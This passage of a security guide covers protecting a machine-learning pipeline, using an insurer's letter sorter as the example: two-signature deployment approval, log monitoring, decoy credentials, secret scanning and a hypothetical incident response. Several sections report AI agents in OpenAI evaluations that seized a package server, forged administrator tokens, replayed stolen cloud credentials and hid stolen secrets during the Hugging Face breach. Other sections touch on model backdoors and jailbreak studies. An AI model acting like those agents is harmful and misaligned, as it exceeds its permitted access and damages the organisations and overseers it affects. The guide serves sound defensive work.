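The figure usually given for October is about 49,000 downloads, which Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, attributes to Wiz. Repeated downloads probably inflate this count too, but it is for the package and may leave out people who downloaded the container images. Those images were available for about two and a half hours under general tags such as `latest` and `main-stable`, which many servers follow automatically. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

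According to Martin, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. A credential that expired after an hour might have been useless by then, but a permanent key would have worked until somebody revoked it.

A customer could have avoided both attacks by waiting a day before installing any new version. PyPI quarantined the March versions in under an hour and the October version in under two hours. But a delay also holds up urgent fixes, and attackers exploited the marimo notebook flaw within ten hours of its announcement. The insurer can make the delay automatic and let two engineers waive it for a security fix after checking where the new version came from.

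### An approval that a stolen token can't give

The insurer wants a second person to approve every deployment of the letter sorter. GitHub can enforce this with a list of required reviewers for the `production` environment, and it can prevent the person who started a deployment from approving it. The insurer should also switch off the option that lets administrators skip the approval.

These settings would stop a compromised job and a careless engineer. After October, the insurer has to assume they won't stop somebody with an owner's token, who can change the settings. It should therefore put the final check in a system that its GitHub administrators don't control.

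1. The pipeline builds and signs the image as before.
2. A program outside GitHub shows the approver the image's hash, the source repository and commit, and the evaluation results. It compares the repository's name with the expected one, because people easily miss a hyphen.
3. The approver signs the hash with a physical security key that requires a touch for each signature.
4. The production servers run the image only if it carries both signatures. A different team administers the rule that tells them to check.

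An intruder with every GitHub token the insurer owns could still use the pipeline to produce a correctly signed image, but the image would lack the second signature. To get around that, they would have to deceive the approver, steal the physical key or also gain administrative access to the servers.

This rule must also apply to the deployment credential. Its holder should be able to propose a new image to the servers but not change which signatures the servers require. Otherwise, someone who stole the credential could remove the signature check.

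For an insurer that updates its letter sorter once or twice a month, the approval takes a few minutes each time. The main difficulty is an urgent repair when the usual approver is on holiday. Three employees with their own keys would cover most absences, and the insurer would have less reason to relax the rule in a busy week, as LiteLLM did.

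## Monitoring model pipelines and responding to a compromise

A second signature can keep an intruder's image off the insurer's production servers, but to detect the intruder, someone has to spot the signs in the logs and act on them quickly. In the May 2026 attack that began in a marimo notebook, the intruder copied an internal database within about an hour of getting in, so a weekly log review would have come far too late.

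Each job should send its logs to a separate cloud account while it runs, because code that takes over a machine can edit or delete any logs still on it.

### Five layers to watch

The thresholds and deadlines below are suggestions for a company with one security engineer on call at night.

| Layer | Log source | Alert | Usual false alarm | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream changes | A daily query to the hub about every model in the internal registry | A repository has moved, disappeared or changed its weights | A publisher renames its account or tidies up | The engineer responsible for the model, within two working days |
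| Downloads that bypass the registry | Firewall and DNS logs | Any job except the fetch job contacts a model hub | A library fetches a small helper model on first use | The pipeline team, the same day |
| Hub and cloud tokens | The cloud provider's audit log and the hub's token records | One credential appears on two networks within an hour | A runner starts in a new region | The security engineer on call, within 15 minutes |
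| Worker behaviour | A sensor that records processes, file reads and connections | A program that loads models starts a shell | A package compiles code the first time it runs | The security engineer on call, within 15 minutes |
| Model behaviour | The results of a nightly test | More than 2 of 500 reference answers change | Someone updated the serving software | The engineer responsible for the model, the next morning |

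For the upstream check, a script can call `HfApi().model_info("example-lab/short-text-base")`, which returns the repository's current name and latest commit. The script has to compare the returned name with the requested name, because the hub redirects old addresses and the query succeeds even after the repository has moved. New commits are common and often change only the model card, so the script should raise an alert only when a commit changes the weights, tokenizer, configuration or Python files.

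None of this is urgent for production, which runs on the approved copy. An unexplained change is still a reason to ask whether somebody has taken over the account, and whether they already controlled it when the insurer made its copy. A change of owner is the hardest to spot because the account name stays the same if a thief logs in as `example-lab`, or if another company buys Example Lab and keeps the account. The only sign may be a burst of commits after a year without any.

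The firewall log doesn't show a model that arrives from an unlisted site or on an engineer's laptop, so each production job should also log the hash of the model it loads. A hash that isn't in the approval records should raise an alert.

Thieves often use a stolen credential from machines that its owner has never used. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the intruder in the marimo case replayed cloud credentials from 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a large network company. A blocklist of suspicious addresses would probably have missed them, since many legitimate services run on the same network, but a rule that counted the networks each credential was used from could have caught them. Elastic also recommends an alert for the first time a credential is used to look up its account with the cloud provider, since thieves do this early and established jobs rarely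 need to. The hub token is harder to monitor because Hugging Face holds the records of its use, and a free account may not show them.

Elastic advises security teams to monitor the workers for outcomes, such as a read of stored credentials or a connection to an unusual address, instead of trusting everything an approved program does. Teams can then silence routine alerts for a particular type of machine, such as those for package installations on a build server, while keeping credential alerts on everywhere.

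Alerting only on shells would have missed the first theft at Hugging Face in July, so the insurer should also alert on any loader that opens `/proc/self/environ` or reads outside its input folder. Debugging tools will occasionally trigger this alert. The July intruders also sent commands and results through Hugging Face's own datasets, so a job that normally only downloads is suspicious if it starts uploading, even to an address the firewall allows.

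The nightly test works like the one for hosted models, but uses 500 letters with known answers, kept in storage that the pipeline can read but not change. If the model and its software haven't changed, the answers should stay the same, except for a few borderline letters when the hardware differs. The test can reveal a swapped tokenizer or a faulty update. Like the approval test, it can miss a backdoor, so the insurer should also chart how many live letters go to each department. It should investigate a sudden drop in letters classified as complaints, although sudden changes can also have ordinary causes, such as a hailstorm that increases claims.

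### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key but grants no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. Security companies also call decoys honey tokens or canaries. The insurer creates a cloud identity with no permissions, gives it a key and puts that key in the fine-tuning job's environment under a tempting name such as `DEPLOY_KEY`. It then sets an alert to page the on-call engineer whenever the key appears in its cloud audit log.

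Each stage should have its own decoy key, so that the alert shows where the thief found it. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) suggests placing another decoy key where only an administrator of the machine can read it. If that key also appears in the log, the intruder has taken over the whole machine.

Decoys are useful because the other signs of an intruder are often weak. At Hugging Face, the reconnaissance consisted of small probes, each too minor to trigger an escalation, according to an article from SANS, a security training institute. The article's writer also helped write an industry post-mortem on the breach. A single use of a decoy key justifies waking someone, since no legitimate program needs it. The main exception is the insurer's own secret scanner, because some scanners test the keys they find by trying to log in with them. The security team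 needs a private list of decoys to recognise these login attempts.

There is some evidence that AI agents would try decoy credentials. OpenAI found that one of its agents' July workloads checked a stolen pair of cloud-storage keys and then told other agents that the keys worked. It would probably have checked a decoy placed beside them too. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Cox quotes, OpenAI argued that decoys also slow agents down, since any credential they find might be a trap.

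The alert comes when someone uses the key, which may be days after the theft. A thief who only wants customers' letters can read them with the job's real credential and never touch `DEPLOY_KEY`. Cox, who works for the decoy vendor Tracebit, accepts that an attack could avoid every decoy, though he considers this hard when there are many. The insurer can set up a handful of decoys in an afternoon, so they are worthwhile even if they miss some intruders.

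### Scanning for real secrets

The insurer also has to find its real keys in places where they shouldn't be.

| Place | Where secrets hide | How to scan |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Code, settings and old commits | Check each commit on the engineer's computer, and the full history of every branch once a month |
| Notebooks | Saved output as well as code | Scan the whole notebook file before stripping its output |
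| Logs | Settings and error messages that a program printed | Scan every day, after decoding common encodings such as Base64 |
| Model files | Configuration, model card and saved training settings | Search the raw bytes without loading the model |

Engineers easily forget to check model files for secrets. The training program in Transformers saves its settings beside the model in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`, and those settings can include a hub token. An engineer who uploads the whole folder publishes the token with it. Many scanners skip binary files like this one by default. A model that writes text can also memorise a key from its training data and repeat it later, so the team should scan the data before training. The letter sorter can't repeat a key this way because it can only output the name of a department.

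People are poor at finding secrets by eye. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *IssueGuard*, asked 50 developers, testers and managers to look for secrets in reports of software problems before submitting them. Although they knew what they were looking for, 66% submitted at least one report containing a secret they had missed.

The same study compared scanners on text from such reports. Precision is the share of alerts that were real secrets, and recall is the share of the secrets that the scanner found.

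| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| IssueGuard on 178 other projects | 51.0% | 86.7% |

About half the alerts from TruffleHog or Gitleaks are false. IssueGuard adds a small language model that reads the text around each possible secret, which removed most false alarms in the main test but far fewer in the other projects. The recall figures are probably too high for all three tools because the researchers built their test set by searching for 761 known patterns, which would have missed secrets in unusual formats, such as internal passwords.

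Logs deserve particular attention when AI agents are used. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions and scripts, and found credential problems in 520 of them. Among the individual problems caused by carelessness rather than malice, 73.5% came from code that printed a secret while running. The agent's software passes printed text to the language model, so a user could get the secret by asking for it.

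Chen and colleagues also found that keys developers had removed from 107 repositories remained in more than 50 copies made by other people, so the insurer has to revoke any live key that a scan finds.

### How Hugging Face noticed the July breach

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signs of trouble from daily noise in its security telemetry, the records that its servers and sensors produce. The company says it detected the intruders from several signals taken together.

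The warning didn't reach a person quickly enough. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but the system failed to connect them and ranked them too low. Hugging Face, quoted by Cox, says this failed to trigger the on-call team, "costing precious time in the response". The day also mattered, as about 44% of the agents' recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July. The last was on Monday afternoon, after staff had cut the agents' network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

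OpenAI had a different failure with the same agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using a package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Eight days later, after the server had failed, OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it.

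The alert on 27 June reached the right people, but they needed a rule, agreed in advance, for when to stop a job. Faster paging would not have helped. The insurer can require that a job be stopped, before anyone investigates, whenever a decoy is used or a loader starts a shell. Stopping a training run wrongly wastes a few hours of computing. Rules this simple don't depend on a language model, but the insurer can use one to rank everything else.

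### Forensics when hosted models refuse

Hugging Face then had to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, its staff had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents used as a base, and matched them with records from the dataset workers. Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from distractions. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

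Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

GLM-5.2 also helped to decode what the agents had sent out. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had split, scrambled and compressed the rest. If the staff had relied on that search alone, they would not have known to revoke the others.

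The agents made this easier than a careful attacker would have, because they often left their encryption keys behind, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. They also repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed sophisticated attacks with pointless commands. Elastic suggests using such signs to recognise an automated attacker, but only alongside stronger evidence. The agents' stray notes and benchmark code made some of the evidence misleading, and a language model can also misread the evidence it analyses. Before the insurer reports a fact from such an analysis to a regulator, an employee should find the log entry that supports it.

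Hugging Face might have been able to arrange access to suitable commercial models before the incident. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). By that measure Hugging Face was unprepared, and it partly concedes this by advising defenders to have a model tested and ready before an incident.

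Enrolment might not have solved the problem. PromptArmor notes that Anthropic's programme covers its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, so it might have unblocked only one of the two models that noze names. SANS says that almost every defender is outside such programmes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, used OpenAI's announcement to call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which a programme with an admission list doesn't provide. Hugging Face also said that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

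Even full access would have meant sending live credentials and attack records to another company. For the insurer, whose logs may contain customers' letters, that is the stronger reason to keep a model in-house. The insurer can also apply to the access programmes, since applying takes little effort. It should test in advance whichever model it chooses, using logs from a practice attack, because a model that summarises letters well may still refuse or fail to decode a script.

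### A compromise in the fine-tune stage

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon one of the insurer's engineers upgrades a training package. The release notes list a security fix, so two engineers waive the usual one-day delay. The new version is malicious. Each time the fine-tuning job runs, the package uploads the environment variables and the training letters to the attacker's account at the experiment-tracking service. The firewall allows the uploads because the job needs that service for its own records.

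The job runs on Friday evening, Monday morning and early Tuesday. The Monday run produces version 1.4.0 of the letter sorter, which passes its tests and goes live at 15:00. At 03:06 on Tuesday, somebody tries the decoy `DEPLOY_KEY` from an unfamiliar network.

| Time on Tuesday | Step | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| 03:06 | Alert | The audit log pages the security engineer on call |
| 03:14 | Stop jobs | The engineer cuts the training machine off from the network, switches off the job's schedule and freezes deployments |
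| 03:20 | Preserve logs | The engineer copies the machine's memory and disk, and locks the CI/CD, firewall, storage and cloud logs against deletion |
| 03:40 | List the secrets | A second engineer finds three real secrets that the job could read |
| 03:45 | Revoke | They cancel all three and issue no replacements |
| 04:00 | Confirm | They try each old credential from another machine, and one still works |
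| 07:30 | Rebuild | The pipeline team builds a new training machine from files with known hashes |
| 08:40 | Find the models | The team identifies three suspect models and takes 1.4.0 out of production |
| 10:30 | Notify | The insurer begins its reports to authorities and suppliers |

At 03:14, the engineer leaves the training machine on, because shutting it down would erase its memory, which may hold the malicious code in readable form. The CI/CD system normally deletes disposable machines when a job ends, so the insurer needs a setting that keeps them when an alert fires. If the stolen credential could change production, the engineer should revoke it before copying anything.

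Besides the two secrets the stage is supposed to hold, the copied disk contains an employee's hub token that someone left in the container image's home folder months ago. The list has to cover every secret the job could read, including any missing from the insurer's records. Searching the intruder's own files can also reveal exposed secrets. When OpenAI searched an outside account its agents had used for storage, it found Hugging Face credentials there and passed them on. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

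Issuing new keys first would avoid an interruption, but it could put them on a machine the intruder still controls. It also makes the old keys easy to forget, as happened with LiteLLM's leaked master key. Here the interruption affects only training, because the live sorter uses none of the three secrets.

The training-data credential would expire by itself, but the copy the job received just before 03:14 is valid for almost an hour. The engineers tell the cloud provider to refuse every credential it issued to this job before 03:45. They also suspend the rule that lets the job request new ones.

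Cancelling tokens isn't enough if an intruder has the key that signs them. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run at OpenAI found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used it to make a new administrator token, so they didn't have to rely on a program still running there. The insurer's fine-tuning job holds no key of that kind. If it did, the engineers would have to replace the key and search shared storage for copies.

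At 04:00 the tracking service still accepts the old key because the tired engineers revoked another key with a similar name. They revoke the right one at 04:06, repeat the test and save the refusal as evidence. The test should be a harmless request, such as asking for the account's name, and it's worth repeating after 15 minutes because some services take a while to apply a revocation.

The pipeline team rebuilds the old machine instead of trying to clean it. Hugging Face's responders couldn't tell the agents' leftover benchmark code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt wherever they were in doubt. According to SANS, they replaced about a third of the company's infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists rebuilding and large-scale credential replacement among the measures that worked. The insurer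 has only one machine to rebuild. It uses the package versions from before Friday and a fresh copy of `short-text-base`, and checks both against the hashes in its separate approval records. It issues new credentials only after that.

The team finds the affected models by searching the `dependencies` field of its AIBOM entries and the records of past jobs for the malicious package version. The search has to start from Friday, when the package arrived, not from the time of the alert. It turns up two finished models and one half-trained one, and shows that the evaluation job didn't use the package. The team quarantines all three models as evidence and puts version 1.3.0 back into production.

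Version 1.4.0 had sorted about 600 letters by then. The team runs them through 1.3.0, and staff read every letter on which the two versions disagree. Most disagreements will come from ordinary differences between two training runs, but the two versions would probably also disagree on a letter with a planted trigger. The check takes perhaps an hour and also finds letters that went to the wrong department.

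The firewall log shows that each run uploaded about 40 megabytes to the tracking service, compared with 2 megabytes for a normal run. The training set contains 60,000 letters of roughly 2 kilobytes each, or 120 megabytes. Text often compresses to about a third of its size, so the whole set could fit in one run's upload. The insurer therefore has to assume that every letter left the company on Friday evening.

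That makes it a reportable breach under the GDPR. If the insurer counts its 72 hours from the alert, to be safe, its report to the data protection authority is due by 03:06 on Friday. The letters contain health details, so it will probably have to inform the customers too. Under DORA, a financial firm must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the insurer classifies this one at 09:30, its first report to BaFin is due by 13:30. The data protection officer therefore needs a call during the night, even though the formal reports come last.

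The insurer should also write to the package's maintainers and to PyPI, which can withdraw the malicious version before other companies install it. It should also tell the tracking service, which can close the attacker's account. The service's records may show whether anyone has downloaded the letters.

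## Where ordinary DevOps practice falls short for machine learning

In the insurer's hypothetical compromise, only the search for suspect models was specific to machine learning. The rest could have happened to any software team, and DevOps, the practice of building, testing, releasing and running software as one largely automated process, has good methods for handling it.

The most damaging known incidents of 2026 suggest that machine learning needs little beyond ordinary DevOps practice. LiteLLM's two compromises resulted mainly from permanent credentials, an unpinned scanner and a leaked key that nobody revoked. The intruders at Hugging Face entered through a dataset loader but spread through a shared credential with excessive permissions and an unblocked metadata service. Ordinary security practice has covered all of this for years. According to joint guidance from NCSC New Zealand and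 its partners, most risks to machine-learning infrastructure and hardware "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems".

An organisation that hasn't fixed these basics should start there. But that sentence in the guidance covers only infrastructure and hardware, and the same document treats maliciously altered models as a separate risk that can be hard to detect before testing. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because a backdoored model may leave no traces that anyone would think to look for, whereas a stolen key shows up in login records.

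Six common practices rest on assumptions that hold for most software but only partly for models.

| Practice | What it assumes | What differs for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | A person can read a change and predict its effect | The change is millions of numbers |
| Reproducible builds | The same source gives the same file | Training again usually gives a different file |
| Vulnerability patching | A flaw has an identifier and a fixed version | A flaw in the weights often has neither |
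| Dependency lists | The list names everything that shaped the program | Most lists omit training data and parent models |
| Short-lived credentials | The job ends before the credential does | Training can run for days |
| Version control | The team commits its work | Notebooks and experiments often stay outside |

### Code review

When an engineer changes the script that prepares letters for the sorter, a colleague can read the changed lines, but when the fine-tuning job produces a new version of the model, Git shows only that one large file has replaced another. A program could list the differences, but fine-tuning all of the sorter's 140 million weights usually changes nearly every one slightly, which is far too many for a person to review. Reading them all still wouldn't reveal which letters the change affected, because each answer depends on many weights together.

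Companies also run compiled programs that nobody can read, but a reviewer can read their source code. The closest equivalent for a model is its training script, settings and data. The insurer can review the script and settings for its own fine-tuning, but the 60,000 letters in the training data are too many to read. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few training examples can be enough to add a backdoor. If 50 of the letters were malicious and a reviewer read 600 at random, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it.

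The usual adaptation is to compare how the versions behave, as the insurer did when staff read the letters on which versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 disagreed. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because two versions that each get 84 of 2,000 letters wrong have the same score but could disagree on as many as 168 letters. Staff can read 168 letters in an hour or two, but checking a model that writes long answers takes much longer. Comparing behaviour can find broad changes but will miss a hidden trigger, as the approval tests do.

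The comparison also has to separate real changes from numerical noise. The same weights and prompts can produce different text on different graphics processors (GPUs), or when the software processes a different number of requests at once, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The insurer should therefore test both versions on the same type of machine with the same settings, which costs nothing extra if it plans ahead.

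### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source and get an identical file. An outsider can then compare hashes to detect code that someone secretly added during the original build. NCSC New Zealand recommends this for models too, with developers releasing a model's components and build instructions so that users can build the model themselves and verify it with a checksum.

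With ordinary training tools, that checksum will usually fail even if nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the answer. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

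Donaghy and colleagues describe further causes. Different processors generate different random numbers from the same seed (the starting number for a program's random choices). With conventional software, changing the number of GPUs also changes the order in which the model sees its training data. Many machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine and software, but not necessarily on another type of processor.

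In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences affect behaviour. They tried 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, on language models with a billion weights and compared which ones worked on each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

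| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same trained base model, followed by the same safety training in a different order | 0.985 |
| The same data and seed, but separate training runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

In one study, repeating a training run with its original seed produced a model that differed from the first almost as much as one trained with a new seed. Across all 25 training datasets, only 27% of pairs of models from different runs were most vulnerable to the same type of attack.

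The insurer fine-tunes from one pinned base model, so its situation is closest to the first row and better than a reader might conclude from these numbers. If Example Lab retrained `short-text-base` from scratch on the same data, the insurer should test the result as a new model. The experiment measured refusals by models that write text, so a sorter could behave differently.

Exact reproduction is possible, but it requires special software. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model called Open-1B with software that fixes the order of every sum and every piece of data. They published the data, the code and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Many volunteers could check the whole run by dividing up the steps.

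Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on far less text than a comparable open model and scores lower on benchmarks. A successful audit would prove that Gensyn used the data it declared, which would rule out a backdoor added through undisclosed data. It wouldn't prove that the declared data is harmless.

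Developers who control their own hardware may lose less speed when they make models deterministic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one set of GPU programs, rewritten to add numbers in a fixed order when a model runs, loses about 20% of its speed at multiplying matrices. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

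The insurer could fine-tune the sorter twice in deterministic mode, on two machines of the same type, and compare the hashes. A mismatch would mean that something had interfered with one of the runs or that the setup wasn't fully deterministic. This check doubles the computation and misses a malicious package installed on both machines. For a letter sorter, a signed record of the commit, data and package versions behind each model is probably enough. Staff can use that record to trace a model, but an outsider has to trust the pipeline that wrote it.

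### Vulnerability patching

The Transformers flaw that let code run through a configuration file fits the ordinary DevOps process. It has an identifier, CVE-2026-4372, a list of affected versions and a fix that users can install. Flaws in loaders and other software around a model can be handled the same way.

There is no settled equivalent for a flaw in the weights, such as a phrase that makes a model misbehave. The AI Vulnerability Database assigns identifiers to flaws in AI systems, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and notes that the database doesn't cover problems in deployment. A scanner that relied on it would therefore detect very few flaws.

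Reporting a flaw can be difficult too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Users of hosted models also often can't tell which version they are using. After the vendor fixes a flaw, outsiders may no longer be able to reproduce it, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains, so it is hard to establish who was affected and when.

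Fixing the original model doesn't fix models derived from it. When a library's developers release a repaired version, teams that use the library can install it. But a fine-tuned model contains its own altered copy of the parent's weights, so its owner has to repeat the fine-tuning on a repaired parent or a different one.

Nguyen and colleagues traced these family relationships for the 16,977 flagged models in their study. They found that 136 had served as the base for 419 other models, which users had downloaded 22,963 times in total. Four popular bases accounted for about half of the 419. Of the flagged models, 3,765 had a named parent, and in 57 cases that parent was also flagged.

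Protect AI had flagged 43 of the 419 derived models, or about 10%. This isn't a reliable rate of inheritance, because many derived models may never have been scanned. Most of the 24 models derived from the sentiment model `lxyuan/distilbert-student` were unscanned, and only four had moved to safetensors. The record of which models derive from which is also incomplete, since it relies on tags that publishers add themselves.

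In practice, teams adapt by tracing the affected models, going back to an earlier version and fine-tuning again from a different parent. The insurer can quickly find the affected models by searching the parent-model field in its AIBOM. Repeating the training and tests might take two days for the letter sorter, but a company with 30 models from one parent would have to do it 30 times. Going back to an earlier version is reliable only if that version came from a sound parent. The new model also needs a test for the specific flaw, and there may be no test for a hidden trigger.

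### Dependency lists

A Python project usually lists the packages it needs in one file, which a scanner can compare with known vulnerabilities. That file rarely mentions models, and a model's name often appears only in the line of code that loads it.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined the February 2024 versions of 401 open-source applications that use ready-made models. In 58.9% of them, the models appeared only in the source code. 21.2% named all their models in a configuration file or documentation, and 12% specified a version for any model. Projects with several models were the worst documented, and only 13.5% of them listed every model outside the code. The data is almost three years old, so practice may have improved since.

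An AIBOM can fill this gap, and the insurer's fine-tuning job should write the entry automatically, since people forget to update lists. The job already has access to the parent model's commit, the package versions and the hash of the training data. Setting this up might take a few days. The entry will still list the base model's training data as unknown.

Recording the training data also creates a conflict with privacy law. The insurer could easily store a full copy of the training letters, but it can't keep them indefinitely just because an investigator might want them one day. It can delete the letters when their retention period ends and keep only a list of reference numbers and hashes. Staff can then still check whether a particular letter was in the training set, if they have a copy from elsewhere, but they can no longer repeat the training.

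There is little evidence yet on whether AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) shorten real investigations. Searching the code for model names is an unreliable substitute, because some programs choose the model only when they run.

### Short-lived credentials

Suppose the insurer trains a larger model for 72 hours and its cloud provider issues credentials that last one hour. The job needs 72 credentials in a row, or 87 if it renews each one after 50 minutes to leave a safety margin. That many are impractical to renew by hand, so an engineer in a hurry may put a permanent key on the machine that the job can use to request new ones. A thief who copies that key can request credentials too.

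The training job should instead keep repeating the exchange that the deploy job makes once. The cluster gives the training job an identity token and replaces that token before it expires. The cloud provider's software library trades each new token for another one-hour credential. When the job ends, the cluster stops issuing tokens, and the last credential expires within the hour.

Kubernetes and the large cloud providers already support this. The main drawback is that a failed renewal can stop a long job. If each of 72 renewals had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the job never retried, about 7% of runs would stop early. Retrying during the ten-minute margin handles brief faults, and saving the model's progress every hour limits the work lost to longer ones.

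Some jobs can avoid renewing credentials. The insurer's training letters take seconds to copy, so a small program can fetch them and give up its credential before the training package loads. Malicious code in that package could still read the letters but couldn't open the rest of the archive. A job that reads many terabytes during training usually can't do this.

LiteLLM's March compromise supports the case for short-lived credentials, though they don't stop an intruder who still has access to the running job. This practice needs the least adaptation for machine learning because other jobs, such as scientific simulations and large database transfers, also run for days.

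### Version control

Git records only what people commit. An analyst who tries twenty combinations of settings in a notebook may save only the last, or none. The saved notebook may not reproduce its results, because users can run the cells in any order and change them afterwards. Notebook files also mix code with output, which makes two versions difficult to compare.

Experiment trackers fill part of this gap, but they don't automatically record which data a run used or who reviewed the code. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of advice from practitioners, recommends treating training as an automated build job in the CI/CD pipeline. (MLOps is DevOps adapted to machine learning.) It adds that full automation isn't always necessary, for instance when a team doesn't plan to experiment with many models.

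The insurer would address most of the risk by having its internal registry accept a fine-tuned model only if a pipeline job built it from committed code. Analysts could still experiment in notebooks, but they would have to move the successful version into a script before anyone could deploy it. That might take half a day per model. The tracker also adds another outside supplier and another key to protect.

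### How machine-learning teams work

Studies of public code suggest that many teams have made only some of these adaptations. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They usually added a model and kept the old ones. Some developers added a second model just to test the first.

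A pinned model that works has no reason to change every month, so infrequent changes aren't necessarily a problem. A buildup of old models matters more, because the team has to trace each one after an incident and may have forgotten some of them.

*How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) examined 969 projects that import at least one of eight popular tools for managing machine learning. Only 24 of them ran such a tool in a GitHub workflow. Projects also rarely used the tools to validate models. Of 447 projects that used the tracker Weights & Biases, 388 used its training features and 20 its validation features. For MLflow, another tracker, the figures were 189 and 9 out of 400. Some teams may test their models with their own code, which this count would miss. Users of these tools often ask for better CI/CD integration, so part of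 the gap may come from the tools themselves.

In *A Preliminary Investigation of MLOps Practices in GitHub*, Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2022) found GitHub workflows in 155 of 2,516 repositories that appeared to involve machine learning. When they inspected those 155 by hand, only one contained a real application built around a model, and its workflows didn't train or test the model separately. They suspected that most professional work took place in private repositories.

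The newer studies also cover only public code, so they are weak evidence about banks and insurers. An organisation can get better evidence by checking, for each of its models in production, whether a pipeline job built it, whether its record identifies the exact parent model and dataset, and whether anyone compared its outputs with those of the version it replaced.
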